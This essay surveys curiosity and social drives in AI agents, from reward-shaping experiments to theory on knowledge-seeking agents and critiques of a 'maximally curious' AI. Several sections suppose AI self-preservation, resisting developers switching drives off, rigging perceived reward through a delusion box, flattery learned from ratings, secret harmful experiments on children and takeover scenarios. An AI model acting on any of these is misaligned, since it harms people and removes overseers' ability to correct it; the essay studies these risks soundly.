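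Another of their experiments resembles the monkeys' choice between juice and useless information. One agent had all the apples and a button that would send the uneaten ones to another agent. Selfish agents had no reason to press it. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose apples by doing so. On a very small scale, this is a social drive that makes an agent give up another reward.

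The formula is almost as short as the count bonus, so the arithmetic is not what makes a social drive hard to build. But the game showed every agent a running total of each player's rewards. This covered the first three lines in the table above by identifying the other players, keeping track of them and showing how well each was doing. An agent dealing with real people would have no such display. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes another social reward that mixes an agent's own score with the group's average, which requires the same kind of access to other players' scores.

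Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, managed without it. They rewarded an agent for influencing what others did:

influence = Σ P(a, given my action) × log₂(P(a, given my action) / P(a, on average))

The sum runs over every action a that the other agent might take. The average covers all the actions the influencing agent could have taken instead. If another agent turns left 90 percent of the time after a particular signal but 50 percent of the time on average, the signal has an influence of 0.53 bits. If the signal doesn't change the other agent's behavior, the influence is zero.

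In their last experiment, each agent learned to predict the others from their visible actions and used its own predictions to calculate the reward. Groups of these agents collected more apples in Cleanup and Harvest than groups of ordinary agents. The influence agents also beat the earlier results of Hughes and colleagues, without access to other agents' rewards. In an earlier experiment, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements that there was food out of their sight.

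An agent can therefore compute a social reward from its own predictions, just as it computes surprise. But an agent can have influence without being kind. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment and acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways. The guilt term is closer to kindness because it includes how well others are doing, but it can do so only because the game supplies that information.

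### What good performance selects

A second reason to expect curiosity in AI is that it often improves performance, so developers have a motive to add it. The simulations by Singh and colleagues that Barto cites are relevant because the researchers did not decide in advance which reward was best.

In the first experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put food in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. Every function that did better than the best hunger-only function also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be moderate, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

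In the second experiment, the food was in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still encouraged the agent to open boxes during this time, which an observer would probably have called play. As a result, the agent was ready when the food appeared.

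A later experiment tested exploration more directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird that searched three corridors for a worm it could detect only by standing on it. Each time the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The reward had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

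Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0.5 for an action the bird took two steps ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, so it favors actions the bird hasn't taken recently, much like Sutton's exploration bonus.

| Reward | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on neglected actions (b) | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
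|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating almost starved. It got stuck because its model of the world predicted worms where it had found them before. The best reward gave much more weight to exploring than to eating.

However, how much the bird benefits depends on its limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could have searched them in order without any bonus. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for such limitations. This suggests that developers may have less reason to add these rewards to more capable agents.

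In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for curiosity programs by generating about 52,000 candidates of up to seven operations each. They tested half of them by counting how many squares of a simple grid world an agent visited. The best program had only five operations. It trained a network to guess the agent's action from what the agent saw, and rewarded the agent when the guess changed sharply from one moment to the next. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had proposed this before.

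They then tried the 16 best programs on two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". Agents with these programs did about as well as those with published methods, including random network distillation, and clearly better than agents with a constant or random bonus. So a program that computes a curiosity reward can be very short and still work in quite different bodies.

They ran a separate search for the best way to combine curiosity with the task's own reward. The winner was roughly:

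total reward = (1 − t/T) × curiosity + (t/T) × task reward

At the start of a life of T steps (t = 0), the agent's reward comes almost entirely from curiosity. By the end, nearly all of it comes from the task. The agent therefore performed better with curiosity as an early motive than as a permanent one.

None of these searches could have discovered kindness, because Singh and colleagues used worlds with only one agent, and Alet and colleagues tested only programs meant to produce curiosity. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) ran a social version of the experiment in the games Cleanup and Harvest. An evolutionary process adjusted a small network that turned the recent or expected rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward.

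Evolutionary theory predicts that cooperation will not evolve if agents meet at random and each agent's reward network is selected on that agent's own score, because an agent that does shared work, such as cleaning the water, helps its rivals. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected that network on the group's total score, while the agents' decision-making networks still competed on individual scores. Cooperation evolved without anyone designing the social reward by hand, although the reward network still received every player's rewards as input.

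Whether selecting for performance favors a social drive depends on whose performance the developer measures. A developer who scores one agent on one task will probably find that curiosity sometimes helps and sympathy rarely does. But developers have a reason to want both if they score a whole team, or ask the people around the agent how it treated them.

### Models that learn from human writing

Language models complicate the comparison because their training text is full of social behavior. People write condolences, apologies and compliments, and they describe what their friends need and feel. A model that predicts this text well can produce sympathetic replies without anyone designing a drive for sympathy.

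Curiosity seems harder to pick up this way, judging by the models that invented familiar programming exercises or left a planted solution unopened. The ranking may well reverse for behavior, because a model can learn to sound kind from text alone but may need further training to explore well. This comparison is loose, since those experiments did not measure sympathy, and newer models explore the games in ARC-AGI-3 very efficiently.

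Byrnes's theory allows for this exception. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which turns observed human behavior directly into the model's own. A brain-like agent would instead do whatever its reward function rewarded. He therefore warns against assuming that such agents would follow instructions sensibly just because chatbots usually do.

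The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Language models have now solved open problems in mathematics, although he also thinks imitation prevents them from working out much beyond what people already know. Developers also train these models extensively with rewards for correct answers. The more a model's behavior comes from such rewards, the less its social behavior can depend on imitation alone.

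A model can imitate a motive without having it. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether the speaker is a nurse or a murderer, and it can write convincing lines for both. Nothing in that training makes another person's wellbeing rewarding in itself. Like the sociopaths in Byrnes's argument, a model could give excellent answers about what kindness requires without being motivated to act on them.

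A better test would resemble the apple button, because a model loses nothing by saying kind words. Researchers could give a model a task in which helping a third party lowered its score, and make sure that neither its instructions nor its training rewarded helping. They could then ask it to play a callous character and see whether it still helped. Even a model that passed might be imitating, because stories are full of people who make sacrifices. But if the model stopped helping when it changed roles, that would be good evidence that it had only been imitating kindness.

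Flattery can have a different origin, because developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the training rewards the model for pleasing them. Such flattery resembles a wish for approval more closely than imitated sympathy does, because approval brings the reward. But it doesn't prove that the model wants approval, since training could have produced only a habit of agreeing.

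Language models could also help to build a social reward for other agents. A programmer no longer has to write the friend detector in the table from scratch, because a language model can read a description of someone's day and judge whether that person is doing well. The agent's reward would then depend on the model's judgment rather than on the friend's actual wellbeing. Byrnes argues that there is no principled distinction between satisfying a specification cleverly and exploiting a loophole in it, so a capable agent might learn to make the friend's day sound good. The wish for approval may therefore be the easiest social drive to carry into AI, because developers can collect ratings. Sympathy is harder because it depends on the other person's wellbeing, which ratings only partly measure.

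## Whether a capable agent would keep curiosity as an end in itself

A programmer can add a curiosity reward in a few lines of code, but a very capable agent might not keep wanting knowledge for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are known for warning that AI could destroy humanity if it became far more capable than any person, think it probably would not. They make this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A trait is convergent if capable minds tend to develop it whatever their goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that investigating new things is convergent, because an agent has to understand the world to change it, but they deny that enjoying the investigation is convergent too.

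Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can learn without curiosity by working out the value of information. It can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it whenever the benefit outweighs the effort. They are answering people who expect a superintelligence to share human feelings. Those people think a mind without curiosity would never learn anything, so a superintelligence that lacked curiosity would add it to itself.

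Soares drew the same distinction in an earlier post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. An AI will probably need the behavior that curiosity produces in people, such as noticing surprises and studying them until they make sense. But it may not have the drive that evolved to produce this behavior in people, or care about discovery as they do. Byrnes similarly notes that a chess program can learn to protect its queen without a built-in motive to do so.

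### The value of trying an unknown lever

Yudkowsky and Soares refer to a textbook problem about levers that pay rewards. In a simple version, an agent has N pulls left and two levers. The first always pays 0.5. The agent has never tried the second, which has a 20 percent chance of paying 1 every time and an 80 percent chance of never paying anything. If the agent stays with the first lever, it will earn 0.5N. If it tries the second lever once and then uses whichever is better, it can expect:

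expected total = 0.2 × N + 0.8 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.6N − 0.4

This is more than 0.5N only if N is greater than 4. With 3 pulls left, trying the second lever is worth 1.4 and ignoring it is worth 1.5. With 100 pulls left, trying it is worth 59.6 and ignoring it is worth 50.

If somebody told the agent for free which kind of lever it was, the agent could expect 0.6N instead of 0.5N, so the information is worth 0.1N. Pulling the lever to find out costs 0.4 on average, because the agent has an 80 percent chance of giving up a payment of 0.5. The information is worth more when the agent has longer to use it. A commenter on Soares's post says animals show the same pattern, with the young more curious than the old.

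After one pull, the agent knows everything about the second lever, so exploring it further has no value, even if the agent has a million pulls left.

An agent with a lasting bonus behaves differently. Suppose the second lever turns out to give no reward, and the agent also receives the bonus that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action. If the agent always pulls the working lever, c is 1 and the bonus is zero, but if it alternates between the levers, c is 2 and the bonus is 0.5 on each step.

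| Behavior | Average pay per pull | Average bonus per pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the working lever | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between the levers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The bonus makes the agent score higher by its own measure if it keeps returning to a lever it knows is dead, although this halves its other rewards. A bonus based on visit counts would eventually fade, but this one never does. A lasting bonus would be useful if dead levers sometimes started working again, as when Sutton opened a shortcut in his maze. But an agent without the bonus could account for that possibility and check the dead lever as often as the chance of a change justified.

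*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information for any such problem as the return the best possible learner could expect from its present position given everything it has observed, minus what it could expect from the same position with only its original beliefs. Watching a noisy television gives an agent plenty of data but no value of information if the data can't help it earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because the agent then has less left to search.

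Lidayan and colleagues point out that an agent that explores only when it expects to gain may never discover the best option. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed and has a 10 percent chance of finding better food on a nearby bush. If it cares mostly about the near future, it should stay on the weed. Likewise, an agent choosing between two levers with three pulls left should never try the second, even if that lever would have given double the reward.

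Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the resources of a galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would make the best one forever. They don't expect a real AI to have such a simple goal, but the example shows how an agent could explore on an enormous scale and then lose all interest in novelty.

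### Payoffs that nobody can foresee

The lever problem is easy because the agent already knows what it might find. But much useful knowledge pays off in ways nobody could have listed in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who digs in an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity and finds buried treasure, even though a calculation might seem to give no reason to dig.

They answer that an agent can learn how often such digging turns up something useful. It can study past discoveries, form a general idea of information that turns out to be useful for unobvious reasons, and set aside time to look for more. For example, if one odd patch in 500 has turned out to hide something worth 1,000, digging is worth 2 on average, so the agent should dig whenever the time and effort it takes are worth less than that, without having to guess what is there.

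They add that human curiosity is poorly adapted to the modern world, because it evolved long before science. People enjoy stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts, but students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics that explains lightning. A superintelligence could adjust its interests much faster than evolution adjusted ours.

This is a good answer for an agent with many past cases to learn from, including human history. It is weaker for discoveries unlike any of those cases, because the agent has to decide which ones are similar enough to use. Human curiosity has the same difficulty, since evolution could favor only the kinds of investigation that had benefited our ancestors.

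### Calculations that are too hard

The ideal calculation is impractical in all but very restricted cases, as Kolter and Ng note in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. With ten levers that each either pay or don't, every pull has 20 possible results, so an agent that traced every possible history of ten pulls would have to consider about 10 trillion histories.

They also prove that a simple algorithm soon comes close to the ideal agent, which explores only when it expects to gain. The algorithm uses a bonus proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and this bonus fades too quickly to meet Strehl and Littman's stricter standard. An agent can therefore approximate the ideal calculation with little compute and without a permanent taste for novelty.

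Some agents do benefit from a permanent curiosity reward, however. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that could see where the worm was but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm was sometimes eight steps away, so a bird that planned fewer steps often saw no route to it. A reward for neglected actions helped such a bird greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. The reward did not help birds that could plan eight or more steps ahead.

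The forgetful bird in Singh and colleagues' experiment did best by exploring forever. But Sorg and colleagues found that a bird that kept track of where it had searched ate about 55 percent more worms than the forgetful one did with its best curiosity reward. They suspect that built-in rewards generally help less as agents become less limited.

Even a superintelligence could not calculate everything, and it might take on harder problems as its abilities grew, so it would probably need rules of thumb such as "look into anything odd if doing so takes little effort". An agent can follow a rule like this as a means to its goals and drop it when it stops working, whereas a built-in reward for curiosity stays in place until someone changes it.

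### Curiosity as scaffolding

A second commenter on Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behavior by planning, but asks how an AI would become that capable without a curiosity drive. The locked box shows the difficulty, because an agent that knows nothing about boxes or food can't estimate the value of finding out what the next button does.

Byrnes's view is compatible with both sides. He thinks a brain-like AI needs the curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world or itself, but that developers could probably switch it off later. By then, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned from experience that investigating surprises helps with such work. People can also seek information without being curious about it. Byrnes describes reading a mind-numbingly boring book because he needed the information in it, even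 though he was more curious about anything else.

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to explore without a curiosity reward, even at the start. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model to choose among three levers, and its only reward came from the levers. Each lever's odds of giving a reward stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds and then changed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70. It learned to explore only when it could remember what it found and use it later. Its score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, and to slightly below zero when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) to 32.

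The model kept exploring the levers even when the researchers trained it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it was not exploring for later gain. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the exploration to variation in its choices. When it had little evidence, small differences in its history led it to pull different levers, and its choices became more consistent as the evidence grew. In a maze-like task that took many steps, the same change in training lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.41, so training it to maximize later rewards too did help there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to investigate by some method that is neither human curiosity nor pure calculation, and the model's exploration of the levers is a small example of such a method.

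However, the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn without exploration, because Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of random actions, which supplied the exploration. Random actions work in small worlds but would take far too long to open the locked box. The first commenter suggests other substitutes, such as the huge record of things people have already tried, or a fleet of robots that pool their experience. Language models start from human writing, so Byrnes's argument applies best to an AI that has to learn everything for itself.

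If developers do use curiosity as scaffolding, they can design it to lose its influence. Alet and colleagues' best program and Dai and colleagues' best schedule both shifted the reward from curiosity to the task. Lidayan and colleagues describe a bonus that needs no schedule:

bonus = γ × (places visited so far) − (places visited before this step)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent has visited 50 of 100 places. Moving to a new place earns a bonus of 0.99 × 51 − 50 = 0.49, and moving to an old one earns 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Once the agent has visited all 100, every move earns −1, so the bonus no longer affects which move it chooses. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form cannot make an agent settle on behavior that sacrifices real reward, provided the quantity the bonus tracks never falls and has an upper limit.

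Developers can also train an agent to explore purely as a means to an end. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option for training AI search agents in which some attempts earn no reward. The agent can still use what it finds in those attempts, so training favors exploration that leads to better answers later.

### Habits that become values

The effects of a reward can last after the reward is gone. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They also say that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They expect these to differ from human curiosity, but an AI could value knowledge as an end without feeling the way people do about it.

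Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built curiosity into animals because it helped them reproduce. If they are right, animals are a precedent for a useful means becoming an end. Training could likewise make curiosity an end in itself for an AI, if it works on the AI as evolution worked on animals. Byrnes's mature AI, by contrast, would be more like the animals in Hull's theory.

An AI may need this less. As the first commenter on Soares's post points out, every kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch, partly through play, because it can't inherit what its parents learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained adult's network. But developers would still have to train the first robot cat, and its copies would inherit any motives it acquired.

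One way to find out would be to take an agent that has learned to explore and put it where exploring no longer leads to reward. If it explores only as a means to reward, it should stop once it has learned this. Rentschler and Roberts did not run this test, because they varied the training conditions but not the conditions a trained model faced.

### Whether an agent would edit the drive out

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. If it changed itself to want happiness or discovery, its future self would be glad about the change but would make fewer cubes. The AI judges the change by what it wants now, so it refuses. They compare this to a person turning down a pill that would make opening car doors delightful.

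The same reasoning should protect curiosity in an agent that already values discovery, since removing the drive would lead to fewer discoveries. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. These claims are compatible because Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish having a drive from endorsing it, just as a person can have a craving and wish to be rid of it.

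Whether the agent with two levers should delete its curiosity bonus depends on what it cares about. Without the bonus, it would always pull the working lever. Its task reward would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 per pull, but its total reward, measured with the old bonus, would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. It should therefore delete the bonus if it cares about task reward and keep it if it cares about the total. If it wants only a high reward signal, it might instead set the bonus permanently to its maximum, which would leave it no reason to investigate anything. We can't tell from a reward function which of these a trained agent would care about. An agent that had come to value discovery would also have a reason to stop developers from switching the drive off, which complicates Byrnes's plan.

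Competition between AIs could matter more than what any one of them prefers. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that agents whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent and understanding more of the world will tend to outcompete others. The essay accepts that an agent with some other goal can do science as a means, but argues that constantly relating what it learns back to that goal puts it at a disadvantage. This disadvantage could be very small for a capable agent, and the essay does not measure it. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake has a disadvantage too, since it will sometimes study things that don't help it compete, like the dead lever.

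Curiosity could carry over into AI in three senses, and these objections leave only the least demanding one, useful exploration, unaffected. The brain's way of computing curiosity may not carry over, because a capable agent could use a calculation, a fading bonus or a learned rule of thumb instead. An agent at any level of ability could want knowledge for its own sake, but one that didn't would have little reason to add that desire. The desire would last only if the agent got it from its designers or its training and then counted discovery among the goals it wanted to protect.

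## What a capable agent driven by curiosity might do

Suppose a very capable agent values knowledge for its own sake, and nothing limits how it gets it. Predictions about such an agent rest on mathematical proofs, small simulations and thought experiments rather than on accidents with real systems. The mildest predicted failure is that the agent would waste its time.

### Lost in patterns

Byrnes worries that an agent with undirected curiosity might run Rule 110 in its head forever and ignore the physical universe, or study the shapes of clouds and pay no attention to people or technology. Rule 110 is a simple computation on a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbor is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbors are all on. Rule 110 can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can, so there is no end to what an agent could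 discover in it.

This differs from the noisy TV problem because the agent is learning. A reward for information gain would prevent this behavior only in an ideal reasoner, which would know everything that follows from the rule as soon as it knew the rule. A real agent has to work out the rows one by one, and each regularity it finds would earn Schmidhuber's compression reward. The agent needs no sensors or experiments, so Rule 110 could be an easier source of reward than anything in the outside world.

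Byrnes's remedy is another drive that directs the agent's attention. The human brainstem makes people attend to faces, and he strongly suspects that it does the same for speech. He guesses that a brain-like AI will need something similar, at least early in training. But a drive to attend to people would also make them a main subject of the agent's curiosity, which might not be good for them.

### Agents that want only to know

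Theorists have described agents with no motive except curiosity. They started from Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every world a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs a teacher to decide what earns reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces the reward with the single goal of exploring the world completely and optimally. No computer could run either agent, but they show what a motive leads to when an agent reasons without mistakes.

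Orseau's agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely worlds. An observation that fits only four of them reduces the total starting probability of the remaining worlds from 1 to 1/2. Further observations can reduce it to 1/8, when only the true world is left. The agent prefers actions whose results it can't predict, because their results rule out the most worlds.

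This works only in worlds without chance. If the agent watches ten tosses of a fair coin, the exact sequence it sees has a probability of 1/1,024, and every further toss halves that. By its own measure the agent is making excellent progress, although it has learned nothing about the coin. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau acknowledged that his agent might stare at television static forever.

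Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by making information gain the goal. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *AIXIjs* (2017) shows the difference on a grid with a source of noise beside the starting square. Agents that sought unpredictable observations stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it.

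Orseau pointed out that a knowledge-seeking agent never faces the choice in the lever problem, because exploring is how it achieves its goal. For the same reason, it has no other goal that would determine when it stops exploring.

### Whether the agent would fool itself

A capable agent might find it easier to change what it perceives than to change the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this using an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation it would have received from the world with any other.

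| What the agent seeks | What it would do with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Show itself the maximum reward |
| A particular goal | Show itself that it has reached the goal |
| Correct predictions | Show itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Mostly leave the box alone |

The reward-seeker's choice depends on how sure it is that the box exists. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that expects 0.5 will start using the box by the time it is 67 percent sure.

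A knowledge-seeking agent learns little from the delusion box, because it wrote the box's program and already knows what it will show. Suppose four of the eight possible worlds contain a delusion box. An agent that always uses the box can learn that it is in one of those four worlds, but it has to look outside the box to find out which one. Orseau suggested in the interview that knowledge may be the only interesting goal an agent can't fake in this way.

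*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs and that their knowledge-seeker has a very specialized goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must be unable to produce every observation at random with equal probability. A box that could do this would be like a television showing static, and the knowledge-seeker would choose to watch it.

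The result also doesn't apply to most of the curious agents that engineers have built. If such an agent cares only about the size of its curiosity bonus, it is a reward-seeker in Ring and Orseau's sense and has the same reason to use the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter or delete the agent's program. The reward-seeker, which could now give itself maximum reward for as long as it existed, behaved like an agent whose only goal was to survive. The knowledge-seeker also tried to survive, because it has to remain intelligent to learn, but survival alone did not meet its goal. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended and stays interested in the real world. That interest is useful to a designer who wants the agent to do science, but it also means that the agent doesn't retreat into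 a fantasy that would be harmless to everyone else.

### Trying everything once too often

Exploration can also be dangerous to the explorer. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption. They proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will end up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem has three premises:

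1. The agent meets a demanding standard called *strong asymptotic optimality*. In any world that a computer program could describe, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position.
2. No course of action in the real world brings close to the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.
3. The agent keeps getting into recognizable situations where some series of actions would destroy it with at least a certain fixed probability.

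If the first two premises hold, then with probability 1 either the agent is eventually destroyed or the third premise stops being true. In the second case, the agent could not reliably destroy itself even if it tried. Cohen and colleagues regard this as incapacity, because an advanced agent with normal abilities in the real world could do so. The term "incapacity" would not suit a program that can only play chess, because such a program was never able to destroy itself.

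One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. The proof shows that an agent that meets the standard could not leave the question open:

1. Suppose the agent eventually gives up jumping.
2. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, except that one more jump would bring maximum reward forever.
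3. The agent has to do well in that world too, and nothing it has seen rules that world out.
4. It therefore cannot give up jumping, or any other series of actions, in any situation that keeps coming back.
5. If each jump has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 jumps with a probability of at most 37 percent and 500 jumps with a probability of at most 0.7 percent. As the jumps continue, this probability approaches zero.

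Exploring less and less often doesn't help the agent. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t hardly ever explores by step 1,000, but its expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 7 after 1,000 steps and 14 after a million. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq also explores less over time, but the theorem still applies to it. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to approach the best possible performance on average over time.

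AIXI avoids this because it doesn't meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an even chance of never giving a reward, and otherwise will start giving 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second lever at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries that lever at step 100 and gets nothing, it will put the chance of the lever ever giving a reward at 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. If the lever starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out, but it also won't do something fatal to find out.

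The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which could be billions of years away. It shows that an agent cannot be safe if it must never miss the best option in any possible world, but no practical agent has to meet that standard. A real system considers a limited range of possible worlds and can decide, as most people do, that jumping off a roof is not worth testing.

The theorem also isn't about curiosity as a motive, because Inq explores in order to find reward. Orseau and colleagues' agent, which seeks only information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since a trap would leave it with nothing new to learn. Presumably it can avoid only traps it has some reason to expect.

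The proof applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. If an agent that meets the standard repeatedly has some minimum chance of starting an epidemic, it will eventually start one or lose the opportunity. Wanting to survive would give an agent a reason to avoid traps, but not to avoid disasters that harmed people but not the agent.

### What a knowledge-seeker would want

An agent can't expect to gain more information from an observation than its uncertainty about what it will observe. A sensor that can only distinguish light from dark yields at most 1 bit per reading, while an instrument with 1,024 distinguishable readings can yield up to 10. An agent that wanted information would want better instruments, and more of them in more places. It would also want computing power to compare hypotheses and, if it liked patterns like those Rule 110 produces, to explore mathematics. The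 instruments and computers would take energy, materials and land that people use for other purposes.

Experiments would be the agent's most valuable tools, because they can separate causes that usually occur together. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that isolation in childhood does or doesn't cause permanent damage to memory. It could study children who were already isolated, but many of them were also neglected in other ways, so both hypotheses might predict similar results. If it isolated several hundred randomly chosen children and compared them with others, it could settle the question and gain almost 1 bit of information.

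Scientists refuse to run this experiment because it would harm the children. The formula for information gain contains only the agent's probabilities before and after the results, so the children's suffering doesn't reduce the reward. Asking for consent could reduce the reward, because volunteers differ from other people and may behave differently when they know someone is studying them. An agent that valued only information gain would therefore have a reason to experiment in secret.

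A capable agent driven by curiosity would have a reason to respect people's rules as long as it depended on people for electricity, equipment or cooperation. The more it could do without people, the more dangerous it would be.

### The hope that people are interesting

Some people expect curiosity to make a powerful AI safe. When Elon Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said the company would build an artificial general intelligence whose main purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. Schmidhuber has made a similar claim.

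Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with an explicit idea of good behavior could easily flip to the opposite.

In 2026, the company, now called SpaceXAI, describes a less radical aim. It writes in *Understand the Universe* that its mission is to build AI systems that can help humanity understand the universe, and that it designed its assistant, Grok, to maximize truth and objectivity. A system could do both without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

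In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original plan by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. An AI that found people interesting might make half of them flourish and the other half suffer as a control group, or keep them in tanks and poke at them. It might dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles, and from then on run simulations that take few resources. Even an AI interested in human happiness would eventually learn enough and move on, as scientists have done after building colonies of contented rats.

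Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their online supplement. They write that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. If developers rewarded an AI for behavior that looked curious, they could not be sure what it had learned to want. It might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune during training because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that there was nothing left to be uncertain about. Or it might be attracted to complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex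 by some definitions.

These last two disasters depend on the choice of formula. An agent that wanted to be certain about everything could benefit from emptying the solar system. But Orseau said that his knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in a similar shortcut, in which an agent jumps into a trap where nothing ever changes so that it can predict everything perfectly. Likewise, an agent that sought information gain would not want to fill the world with noise. So a better definition of curiosity would answer part of Alexander's objection, if developers could make an AI adopt it. It would not rule out the control group or the dissections, because those experiments do produce knowledge.

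The best defense of Musk's idea is that people are irreplaceable and preserving them would take few resources. An agent that destroyed humanity would lose a source of evidence it could never recreate, including evidence about questions it had not yet thought to ask. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an agent that could work anywhere in the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. And if it wanted to know how people live when nobody interferes with them, it would have to leave some of them free.

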